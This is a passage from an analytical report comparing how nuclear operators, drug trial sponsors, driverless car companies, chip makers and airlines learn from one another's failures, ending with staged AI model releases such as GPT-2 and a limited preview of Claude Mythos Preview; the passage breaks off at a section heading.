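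The NRC sees more of INPO's work than the public does. It gets some of INPO's general documents and equipment data, and can observe inspections if the plant's owner agrees. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO reports. The NRC refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally publish them. If the court had ruled the other way, INPO might have stopped supplying them.

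NASA's system for pilots hides only who sent a report, while INPO also keeps the lesson inside the industry. This seems to be more secrecy than candid reporting requires, although the country has only a few dozen plant sites, so an anonymous report would often be easy to trace.

Rees recounts that INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then put pressure on the owner, whose two top executives left the following year. Rees admired INPO, but in this account peer pressure worked best when a regulator backed it. The book relies heavily on interviews with insiders, and since INPO's grades are secret, readers can't check whether poorly graded plants improved faster than others.

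Davis-Besse had another serious problem in 2002, when workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The industry had known since the early 1980s that such leaks could corrode reactor parts. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's resident inspectors had prevented the damage. INPO afterwards issued recommendations that every American plant carried out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, also found in its review of 2010 that safety problems that plants had recognised but misdiagnosed or left unresolved often caused significant events or made them worse. More sharing would not have helped much in cases like these.

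### Conditions that made it work

INPO began with plants that had a lot in common. American reactors came from four manufacturers and were far from identical, but they used similar valves, pumps and diesel generators, and the Beznau incident showed that even a competitor's reactor could mislead its operators in the same way. Plants will have less in common if new kinds of reactor spread. TerraPower, the subject of Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, cools its reactor with liquid sodium instead of water, so it has less use for lessons about pressurisers.

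The founders also did not compete for customers, because in 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own territory. A utility lost nothing by helping a distant plant run better. Some utilities now compete to sell electricity, and INPO reports that they still share safety information, though not data about power markets. It is probably easier to keep an exchange going once its members start competing than to start one among competitors, as AI developers did with the Frontier Model Forum.

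The third condition was a shared fate, which gave Rees's book its title. Within weeks of Three Mile Island, the owners of other B&W reactors had to shut them down for changes. A serious accident anywhere could also turn the public against all nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the insurance of the reactor's owner, which in Devanney's view made them each other's insurers. Congress had added that obligation in 1975, two years before the valve stuck at Davis-Besse. The owners therefore had a financial stake in one another's safety while B&W's engineers were exchanging memos, but they set up a way to share warnings only after one of them had lost a reactor.

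## Drug trials and driverless cars: staged exposure where disclosure had to be compelled

Unlike most American utilities in 1979, drug companies and driverless car companies compete for customers, so each has a reason to keep what it learns to itself. Both industries also expose people to new products in stages, much as AI developers do. Governments eventually forced them to disclose some of what they learn during those stages.

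### How drug trials widen exposure

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before a regulator lets doctors prescribe it. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what doses they can tolerate. The first dose is low, usually a fraction of the one that did no harm in animals, and researchers raise it group by group. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company can stop after any phase, and often does.

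Even phase 3 trials miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the trial can exclude only rates above 1 in 1,000. Other companies' trials of similar drugs could supply some of the missing evidence, but for a long time nobody had to publish the results.

### Nine deaths to one

In 1980 doctors in Nottingham, England, tested lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, on patients who had just had a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats often come before an early death, so cardiologists assumed that suppressing them would save lives. John Hampton, one of the investigators, recalled the trial in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of medical testing. The team randomly assigned 48 patients to lorcainide and 47 to a placebo, and treated them for six weeks. The drug reduced serious irregularities,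 but nine of the patients taking it died, compared with one on placebo.

The team put this down to chance. The overall death rate of about 10% was normal, and the causes of death showed no pattern. The trial was also designed to measure heartbeats, not deaths, and by the rules of the time an unplanned finding was only a hypothesis for others to test. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a later paper on trial statistics, calculated a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in deaths, which means a gap that large would appear in only about one trial in 100 if lorcainide had no effect on survival.

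The investigators tried to publish, but *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper immediately. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and the team moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots. In 1993 somebody remembered the study during a coffee break. The leading journals rejected it again, and it was published only after the team added "publication bias" to the title. Nobody had set out to hide the deaths, but they went unpublished for 13 years because journal editors didn't want the paper and the investigators lost interest in it.

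Meanwhile, doctors were prescribing other drugs of the same class. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally counted deaths among heart attack survivors given two of them, encainide and flecainide, both close relatives of lorcainide. The investigators announced the first results in 1989. They reported more fully in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

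*Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of unpublished and selectively published studies, cites the book *Deadly Medicine* for the claim that these drugs killed more Americans than combat did in wars such as Korea and Vietnam. The death toll behind that claim must be extrapolated, since nobody counted the deaths as they happened.

### What earlier publication could have changed

Publishing the trial in the early 1980s would not have saved anyone from lorcainide itself, because the company had abandoned it. With only 95 patients, the trial was also too small to prove that the drug was lethal. Hampton thinks it probably was, but accepts that nobody can know. Cardiologists might also have ignored the paper. By 1983 other researchers had published doubts about whether drugs of this class did any good, and doctors kept prescribing them.

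The result would still have been timely, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve flecainide until 1985 and encainide until 1986. With nine deaths to one on record for a drug of the same type, FDA reviewers would have had good reason to ask for a trial that counted deaths before these two went on sale. When the lorcainide team published in 1993, it claimed only that the result "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

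Hampton also argues that the trial would have strengthened two reviews, from 1988 and 1989, that combined the results of earlier trials. The first covered 14 trials and found that the odds of an early death were about a third higher with treatment, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The argument is weaker than it looks because both reviews were about lidocaine, an older and more distantly related drug, and the reviewers might well have left lorcainide out.

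Hampton's more troubling point is that keeping a running total of the published trial results as they appeared could have helped prevent tens of thousands of early deaths. Cardiology had no equivalent of INPO's analysts to do this.

### Six volunteers in one morning

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate certain cells of the human immune system. On March 13, 2006, a contractor working for its German developer, TeGenero, gave it to people for the first time, in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the drug and two a placebo. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in animals (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). All six men given the drug developed life-threatening failure of several organs but survived, some with lasting damage.

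The trial had stages, but they were badly designed. TeGenero planned to treat 32 people in groups of eight, raising the dose from one group to the next, but staff injected the first group at ten-minute intervals. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, and symptoms began one to two hours after each dose. By the time anyone could have learned from the first man's reaction, the other five had already received the drug. Neither the UK regulator nor the ethics committee that approved the trial had questioned the intervals.

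The government asked Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to lead an expert group. Duff told reporters the group's proposals would have prevented the disaster. Researchers would have used a lower dose, given it more slowly and waited between volunteers, so perhaps one person would have had a milder reaction, as the NZ Herald reported. None of these precautions requires information from another company.

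The group nevertheless spent a good part of its final report on sharing. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) describes a proposal for regulators in Europe and beyond to quickly collect safety findings from unpublished laboratory and animal studies, and to exchange signs of danger through a database that would be confidential at first. They could do the same with phase 1 trials, including those that had gone badly. A regulator deciding whether to approve one company's trial could then consider another company's failure without either company seeing the other's data. FDAnews' *UK Commission Calls for New Phase I Clinical Trial Rules* instead reported a call for an open-access database covering certain high-risk phase 1 trials, which would have let competitors read the findings.

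Such a database might have held at least one unpublished result. Ben Goldacre, a doctor who campaigns for the reporting of trials, recounts in *Bad Pharma* (2012) that about ten years earlier a researcher had given a similar antibody to one person, with ill effects, and never published the case. A single case would not have settled much, but it might have persuaded someone to wait longer than ten minutes.

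### An exchange that closed

Phase 1 research once had something a little like INPO. The Royal Statistical Society's working party describes a trade association of European phase 1 units that inspected its members every two years and had them share their serious adverse events confidentially each year. From 1991 to 1998 the members recorded 128 such events in about 65,000 participations, or roughly 1 in 500. At that rate a trial with eight participants would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one, so a single unit gains very little experience of a new kind of drug. The association closed in 2003 as its membership fell, and the body that took over its work did not continue the sharing.

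The working party wanted regulators to provide a replacement, since companies already had to send them the data. European rules in force since 2004 give a company seven days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. But those reports go to regulators, ethics committees and investigators, not to other companies. The working party also asked for records of the people who had no reaction, because they are needed to calculate how often reactions occur.

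The regulator did apply the lesson of TGN1412 to other companies' trials. It suspended the trial the next day, then looked for similar ones and found six first-in-human studies, approved or under review, that had not yet begun. All six sponsors agreed to wait for expert advice. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency published a guideline on reducing the risks of such trials.

In January 2016 a man in Rennes, France, fell ill during a phase 1 trial of an unrelated drug and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five volunteers in his group another dose. The man died a week after entering hospital. The agency later revised its guideline, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts. A database would not have helped, because the warning came from the same building and the people running the trial failed to act on it.

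### The duty to post results

Since 2007, American law has required the organisations behind many trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and later post the results there. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) traces the duty to Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. Registration comes near the start of a trial, so outsiders can see that it exists even if its results never appear. Results are normally due a year after completion.

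This would have dealt with much of what went wrong with lorcainide, because nobody needs a journal editor's approval to post results. Rules that took effect in 2017 also require researchers to list every death, whether or not the trial set out to measure survival, and to post results for drugs the FDA has not approved. Before that, a company that abandoned a drug could generally keep its results to itself, even though others may learn the most from abandoned drugs.

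The law still excludes phase 1 trials and small feasibility studies of medical devices, and it generally covers only trials with some connection to the United States. It would therefore not have applied to the early trial of TGN1412, which was run in London for a German company. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, a page by campaigners who monitor compliance, criticizes the law for covering only a narrow subgroup of trials. Phase 1 most resembles a limited AI preview, because few people are exposed and little is known about the risks, and American law lets companies keep these trials private.

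Many organisations also ignore the duty. On March 30, 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials whose required results appeared to be missing or incomplete. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Report Clinical Trial* (2026) reports the agency's finding that 29.6% of the studies past their deadline had posted nothing. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, but its tracking page showed no fines in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Even so, about 70% of the studies past their deadline had posted something, so the duty seems to have made many results public with almost no enforcement.

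### Crash reports for driverless cars

A driverless car company usually begins on public roads with an employee ready to take the wheel. It then removes the employee, adds passengers, and expands to more streets, hours and cities. In California it needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and deploy the cars, and from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The state can therefore halt the rollout at several points.

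The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand information about driverless cars, though it does not license them. On June 29, 2021, it served 108 companies with a Standing General Order, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers makers and operators of automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and makers of the more common systems that steer and control speed while a human driver pays attention. A company must report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash.

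NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the requirements from June 16, 2025.

| What happened | Deadline before the amendment | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| An airbag went off | 5 days | 5 days |
| A truck towed a vehicle away | 5 days | 5 days, for automated driving systems only |
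| A less serious crash with an automated driving system | The following month | The following month, except for minor damage when another vehicle hit the car |
| No crash to report | Monthly confirmation | No report |

NHTSA explained its reasons in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. In 2026, after 14 parties commented on the amended order, the agency kept it unchanged. It expected about 9,600 reports a year from 110 companies, including roughly 5,400 first reports of crashes involving automated driving systems.

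NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. A company may request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions its designers intended, and the written account of the crash. These are the items another company's engineers would most want. Without them, a competitor can learn that a car hit a cyclist at a certain speed, but perhaps not what the car's software misunderstood.

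The order also covers only crashes. A company need not report that its car narrowly missed a child, even if its engineers spend a month studying the recording. Companies don't have to report how far their fleets have driven, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate. Since the monthly confirmations ended, a company no longer has to state that it had no crashes.

These gaps matter less for NHTSA's own purpose, which is to find out whether a particular manufacturer's vehicles have a defect that requires a recall. The order allows for companies seeing one another's reports, because it excuses a company from reporting a crash it knows about only from someone else's report, but it does not require the company to act on what it reads.

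### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was expanding quickly in San Francisco in 2023. On August 10 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state used the stages as intended: the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated.

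On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day, and the two sides disagree about what Cruise showed them. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it. The firm also found that the employees had decided to rely on the video rather than explain what had happened. They did not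 tell the officials that the car had dragged the woman, though many people at Cruise already knew. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video ten days after the meeting.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA, filed within the one-day limit then in force, also left out the dragging. Cruise already knew about the dragging, so more time would not have helped here, although some companies had argued that such a short deadline leads to inaccurate reports.

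On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentation of it. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The law firm had found no proof that employees meant to deceive regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

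The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. The permits mattered far more because Cruise could not keep operating without them, so California could punish a misleading account severely. A company that has finished its rollout and needs no further permits has less to fear from a late or partial report.

### Whether other companies changed their cars

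There is little public evidence that any driverless car company has changed its vehicles because of another company's crash reports. In the closest case, Nvidia and Toyota paused their tests on public roads after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Nvidia said it wanted to learn from what had happened, while Toyota was concerned about the effect on its test drivers. The pauses don't show that either company changed its vehicles, and both companies were reacting to worldwide news coverage, three years before the federal reporting order existed.

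Interviews suggest that companies would be reluctant to help one another. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) spoke to twelve industry employees who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their company. Collecting and labelling the data is expensive, and a company's methods can reveal how its software works and how the company improves it. Even sharing between teams in the same company could become political. The sample is small, but the employees' account is consistent with what companies release, which is mostly recordings of ordinary driving.

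Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could share dangerous situations without sharing the software that handles them, for instance by recreating the situations in a common simulator. The Cruise collision would suit this well because it is easy to describe and any car programmed to pull over after a crash might face the same situation.

Cruise's recall notice was public, so its competitors could have run that test on their own cars, and some may have done so quietly. But the recall applied only to Cruise's vehicles. An airworthiness directive has the same limit, though the FAA can follow it with a rule for other designs, as it eventually did with fuel tanks. NHTSA's crash reports cannot show whether a competitor checked its cars for Cruise's fault, because the order doesn't require companies to report what they did about another company's crash.

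## How much firms learn from one another's failures: the measurements

When an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways, the only other airline that flew the Concorde, had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) cites the case as a sign that airlines learn unevenly even under the same rules.

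Researchers can seldom follow a single lesson from one company to another like this, so they collect records from many firms over many years and estimate how much each firm's accidents or costs changed with its own experience and how much with other firms' experience. If firms learned nothing from each other, only their own experience would matter. The main difficulty is that equipment and regulation improve as the industry's total experience grows, and these improvements can make a firm safer even if it ignores its competitors.

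### Memory chips and wartime ships

The best measurements are of production costs. Early in the life of a new memory chip, as much as 90% of a factory's output can be defective. Engineers adjust the process from one production run to the next, and the share can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, asked how much of this learning reached rival firms. They had quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chips, and they defined a firm's effective experience as

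own output + w × other firms' output.

This has the same form as the sum n_i + q × m_i in the discovery model, with the weight w in place of the pass-through q. The average weight was 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one. Costs fell by about 20% each time effective experience doubled.

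Rivals still contributed more than half of a typical firm's effective experience, because together they had usually made more than three times as many chips as the firm itself. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to each other. Some firms also had joint ventures, but partners did not clearly learn more from each other than from other firms.

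The main weakness is that the firms' costs were secret. Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, which meant assuming how firms competed and how strongly buyers responded to price. The weights fell to about 0.2 when they assumed less responsive buyers and rose to between 0.35 and 0.4 when they assumed more responsive ones. A simplification that made the estimates precise may also have pushed the weights up. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning overall once it allowed for firms making several products at once.

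Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found a similar pattern in American shipyards during the Second World War. Learning from other yards may have raised productivity more than each yard's own experience did. Yet the spillover from one yard to another was small, as measured by Spence's theta, which runs from zero (no spillover) to one (complete spillover). Both results can hold because a yard could learn a little from each of many others. The yards were building for one wartime government, so they presumably had less reason than chip makers to guard what they knew.

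### Why safety lessons may travel differently

A chip maker can count its defective chips after every production run, so it soon finds out whether a borrowed idea works. But fuel tank explosions are so rare that an airline could hardly tell from its own record whether a precaution had helped.

Copying a cheaper process also pays for itself, while copying a safety measure costs money now to prevent an accident the company would probably never have had. This suggests that firms learn less from one another about safety than about cutting costs. On the other hand, aviation regulators more or less publish the lessons of accidents and order companies to adopt them, while nobody does that with a chip maker's production methods. A weight of 0.3 could therefore be too low for airlines and too high for an industry that keeps its failures private.

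Learning to produce cheaply can make a product worse. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson used wartime records of ship quality to show that the yards achieved part of their productivity gains by letting quality fall. A yard that copied a faster neighbour may also have copied some of the neighbour's shortcuts.

Some lessons also become less useful when the product changes. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two cases out of seven. The economist C. Lanier Benkard found that Lockheed's expertise in building the L-1011 airliner carried over only partly from one version to the next, and that the company also lost some of what it had learned. If the same is true of safety lessons, a warning about last year's AI model may be much less useful than one about this year's.

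### Accidents at other companies

The most detailed study of learning from accidents is Haunschild and Sullivan's, which examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They measured industry experience as the total miles all airlines had flown since the start of the period. Across the whole sample, this experience had no detectable effect on an airline's accident rate. It did seem to help airlines that flew many types of aircraft, especially the large major carriers. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines have departments for analysing industry data, or that regulators push them harder.

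That effect is suspiciously large. Taken literally, each doubling of the industry's miles removed about two accidents or incidents per 100,000 departures. The miles doubled about four times during the study, which implies a total drop of about eight, yet these airlines averaged only 2.8. As Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge, their measure also picks up better technology and new regulations, so it can't be used to estimate q.

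Their results on causes are more useful. They sorted the causes of every event into 23 categories and found that airlines improved more after accidents with a mixture of causes. An airline whose past accidents each had moderately more varied causes (one standard deviation more) later had 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. The reduction was 1.66 when causes varied more from one accident to another, again by one standard deviation. Repeated accidents with a single, simple cause helped an airline avoid only further single-cause accidents of the same type.

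An airline executive gave an example. One of the company's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline investigated and found that its emphasis on departing on time had rushed both the pilot and the crew. A competitor that heard only about the missing covers would have checked its own covers. The finding about punctuality would have been more useful to it, but that finding required an investigation.

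How a company performs against its own targets may also affect how much it learns from other companies. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) examines the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its target, it learned more from other railroads' accidents and less from its own. Railroads close to their targets mostly refined what they already did. This result describes a shift between two sources of learning, so it does not provide a value for q either. It also depends on the researchers having correctly inferred each railroad's target.

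*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined rocket launches around the world between 1957 and 2004. It found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. The scale of a failure affected how much they learned from it. Launch failures are hard to conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out, and investigators examine the largest ones very thoroughly. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a special commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Because Madsen and Desai mainly compare failure with success, their study provides less evidence of how far the lessons spread between organisations.

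Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that failures and near-failures in a US commercial bank's own area improved its chances of survival more than those elsewhere did. Banks can learn more from local failures, which are easier to find out about and more likely to be relevant. Another possible explanation is that a bank gains customers when a local rival closes. But near-failures helped more than outright failures did, and a bank that nearly fails usually keeps its customers, so the effect probably includes some learning. A near-failure may also show other banks how to recover.

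### Finding learning in random data

Several of these studies use a method that can find learning where none exists. The usual approach predicts the result of each attempt from the running totals of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried it on computer-generated attempts that each had the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. The method still indicated, far more often than it should by chance, that past failures made later ones less likely.

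The reason is partly mechanical. The attempts after the second failure, up to and including the third, must be a string of successes ending in a failure, because any earlier failure would itself have been the third. The same is true between any two consecutive failures. Within each string, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, so successes appear to raise the risk. Since the true risk is constant, the calculation offsets this by making failures appear to lower it. Running totals also drift over time in a way that makes ordinary tests of statistical significance unreliable.

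Bennett and Snyder list the railroad, launch and airline studies among those with similar methods. They did not reanalyse those studies, some of which made adjustments that may reduce the problem. They applied a corrected method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011, about 1% of which ended in death within a day. After such a death, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die within a day. The estimated increase was about 70%, with a wide margin of error.

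This is not strong evidence that surgeons never learn from failure. The corrected method looked back over at most ten operations, so it could miss a lesson that took a year to work out. A lasting problem at a hospital could also cause several deaths in a row and hide any learning. The result concerns a centre's own failures, but estimates of learning from other firms often rely on running totals too, so they deserve similar caution.

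Evidence from interviews is less encouraging than the older statistics. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported and their lessons are lost.

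### Near misses that look like successes

People can learn from a near miss only if they recognise it as a warning. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared each US airline with its own earlier record from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

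According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss when it fell into a category they recognised and knew had caused accidents before. That leaves out new kinds of failure, which are the most important to find when previewing a new technology.

People tend to treat the rest as successes. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Similar risky approaches had ended safely before. Investigators concluded that the same landing on a longer runway would probably not have caused an accident.

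A near miss can be ambiguous even when the data are good. In one month, monitoring equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 occasions when two aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision, but none collided. Madsen and colleagues ask whether such a record shows that a collision is likely or that the people involved are good at safely operating aircraft close together.

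The study is limited to near misses that someone recorded. Those that looked harmless were probably the least likely to be recorded, so the data may be poorest for the very events from which the study found no learning. The study period also ends just before American airlines began pooling flight data to look for such events, so they may have improved since. Desai had recommended in *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010) that organisations analyse small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major failures. The airline results suggest that this takes deliberate effort, even in an industry with an unusually good safety record.

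### Rough values for the pass-through

Only the chip study gives a weight that can stand in for q, about 0.3. The accident studies suggest when the true value would be higher or lower. The values below are illustrations, not estimates for AI. The middle row starts from a measurement, and the top and bottom rows are guesses. The last column applies each value to the earlier example of five developers with equally large previews.

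| Kind of failure | Illustrative q | Chance that a given developer learns of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss with no obvious danger | 0.05 | 45% |
| Ordinary learning between rivals, as in memory chips | 0.3 | 67% |
| A visible accident in a similar system, with its cause investigated | 0.6 | 82% |

Complete sharing would raise the chance from 39% to 92%. With a q of 0.3, a developer gets about half of that gain, and the other four developers' previews together count for slightly more than its own. If the three rates multiplied to give q (hearing of a failure, finding that it applies and acting on it) are equal, each must be about 67% for a q of 0.3 and about 84% for a q of 0.6.

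Outside investigators could raise all three. In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways in which railroads learn from failure. A railroad can analyse its own accidents, imitate what others did after theirs, adopt an outside agency's recommendations about a particular accident, or follow regulations based on the agency's analysis of accidents across the industry. They stress that outside agencies are important for learning from other companies. An agency can publish what happened, check whether the fault exists elsewhere and press companies to fix it, whereas a company imitating a competitor has to see the competitor's response and guess the reasons for it.

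The speed at which lessons spread also matters. The chips that Irwin and Klenow studied had product cycles of three to five years, so a lesson could take many months to reach a rival and still be useful. A preview of an AI model may last only days or weeks. If a lesson arrives after the model has gone on general sale, the developer can still correct the fault, but the preview will not have protected the public from it. For decisions about whether to widen access, the pass-through could therefore be well below 0.3, even if AI developers eventually learn as much from each other as chip makers did.

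## Limited previews of AI models: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which gave outside researchers time to study it and report findings before the last stage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and two months later it launched two more models of the same class. Both companies published a good deal during these releases. OpenAI wrote mainly about its own model, so other developers could apply the findings to theirs. Anthropic's reports on its preview dealt mostly with flaws in other people's software.

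### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce propaganda or spam, so it first published smaller versions, which had fewer parameters (the values that training adjusts).

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper describing the model |
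| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of larger models' output and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report with early results from outside researchers, and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A better detector and further results |

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model and only moved to what it called a staged release in May 2019.

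OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, and anyone could download each one as it came out. It also ran something closer to a limited preview by letting four research groups analyse the full model before the public had it. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written text fools people. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can recognise output from versions of the model retrained on a particular subject.

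These partners were free to publish. The terms in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, required them to show OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it, which gave OpenAI advance notice of any unfavorable findings.

### Findings that other developers could use

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. Staging should work this way, with evidence from one stage affecting the decision about the next. Another developer with a model of similar size could use the same figures.

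The Middlebury team retrained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Any company planning to publish a model for download could take this as a warning that its own model might be retrained in the same way.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. The company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, and it advised against relying on the detector alone. It also found that larger models' writing is harder to recognise, but that training a detector on such writing makes it more reliable. OpenAI published the detector even though this would help people evade it.

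Some other organisations copied OpenAI's release policy. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and tools, decided not to release its large version of GPT-2. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of a similar model, GROVER. OpenAI had not yet published much evidence, so the researchers were probably following its reasoning more than its findings.

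Private contact between developers was harder. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In a footnote to its announcement that month, it said these conversations meant talking candidly about proprietary systems. It was often unclear whom to contact in another organisation, and nobody had a procedure for discussing unreleased research.

### The objections to staging GPT-2

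OpenAI's caution started an argument among researchers, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and complained that academics could not check its results without the full model. Others soon built their own, including Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University, who released a replica of the largest version in August 2019. They argued that since other people could do the same, publishing it would help researchers prepare for abuse.

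In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. By then other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its plan partly to give future developers a full example of a staged release.

The critics were right that holding back GPT-2 could not keep the technology scarce for long. It is harder to say whether the danger was exaggerated. People ran the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them, and the company admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. It also could not withdraw a released version if someone later discovered a problem.

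Mythos Preview reversed this arrangement. Partners used it through Anthropic's own service or those of large cloud companies, so Anthropic could monitor its use and cut off access. Outsiders could not examine the model without Anthropic's permission and relied on Anthropic and its partners for information about it.

### Who had Mythos Preview

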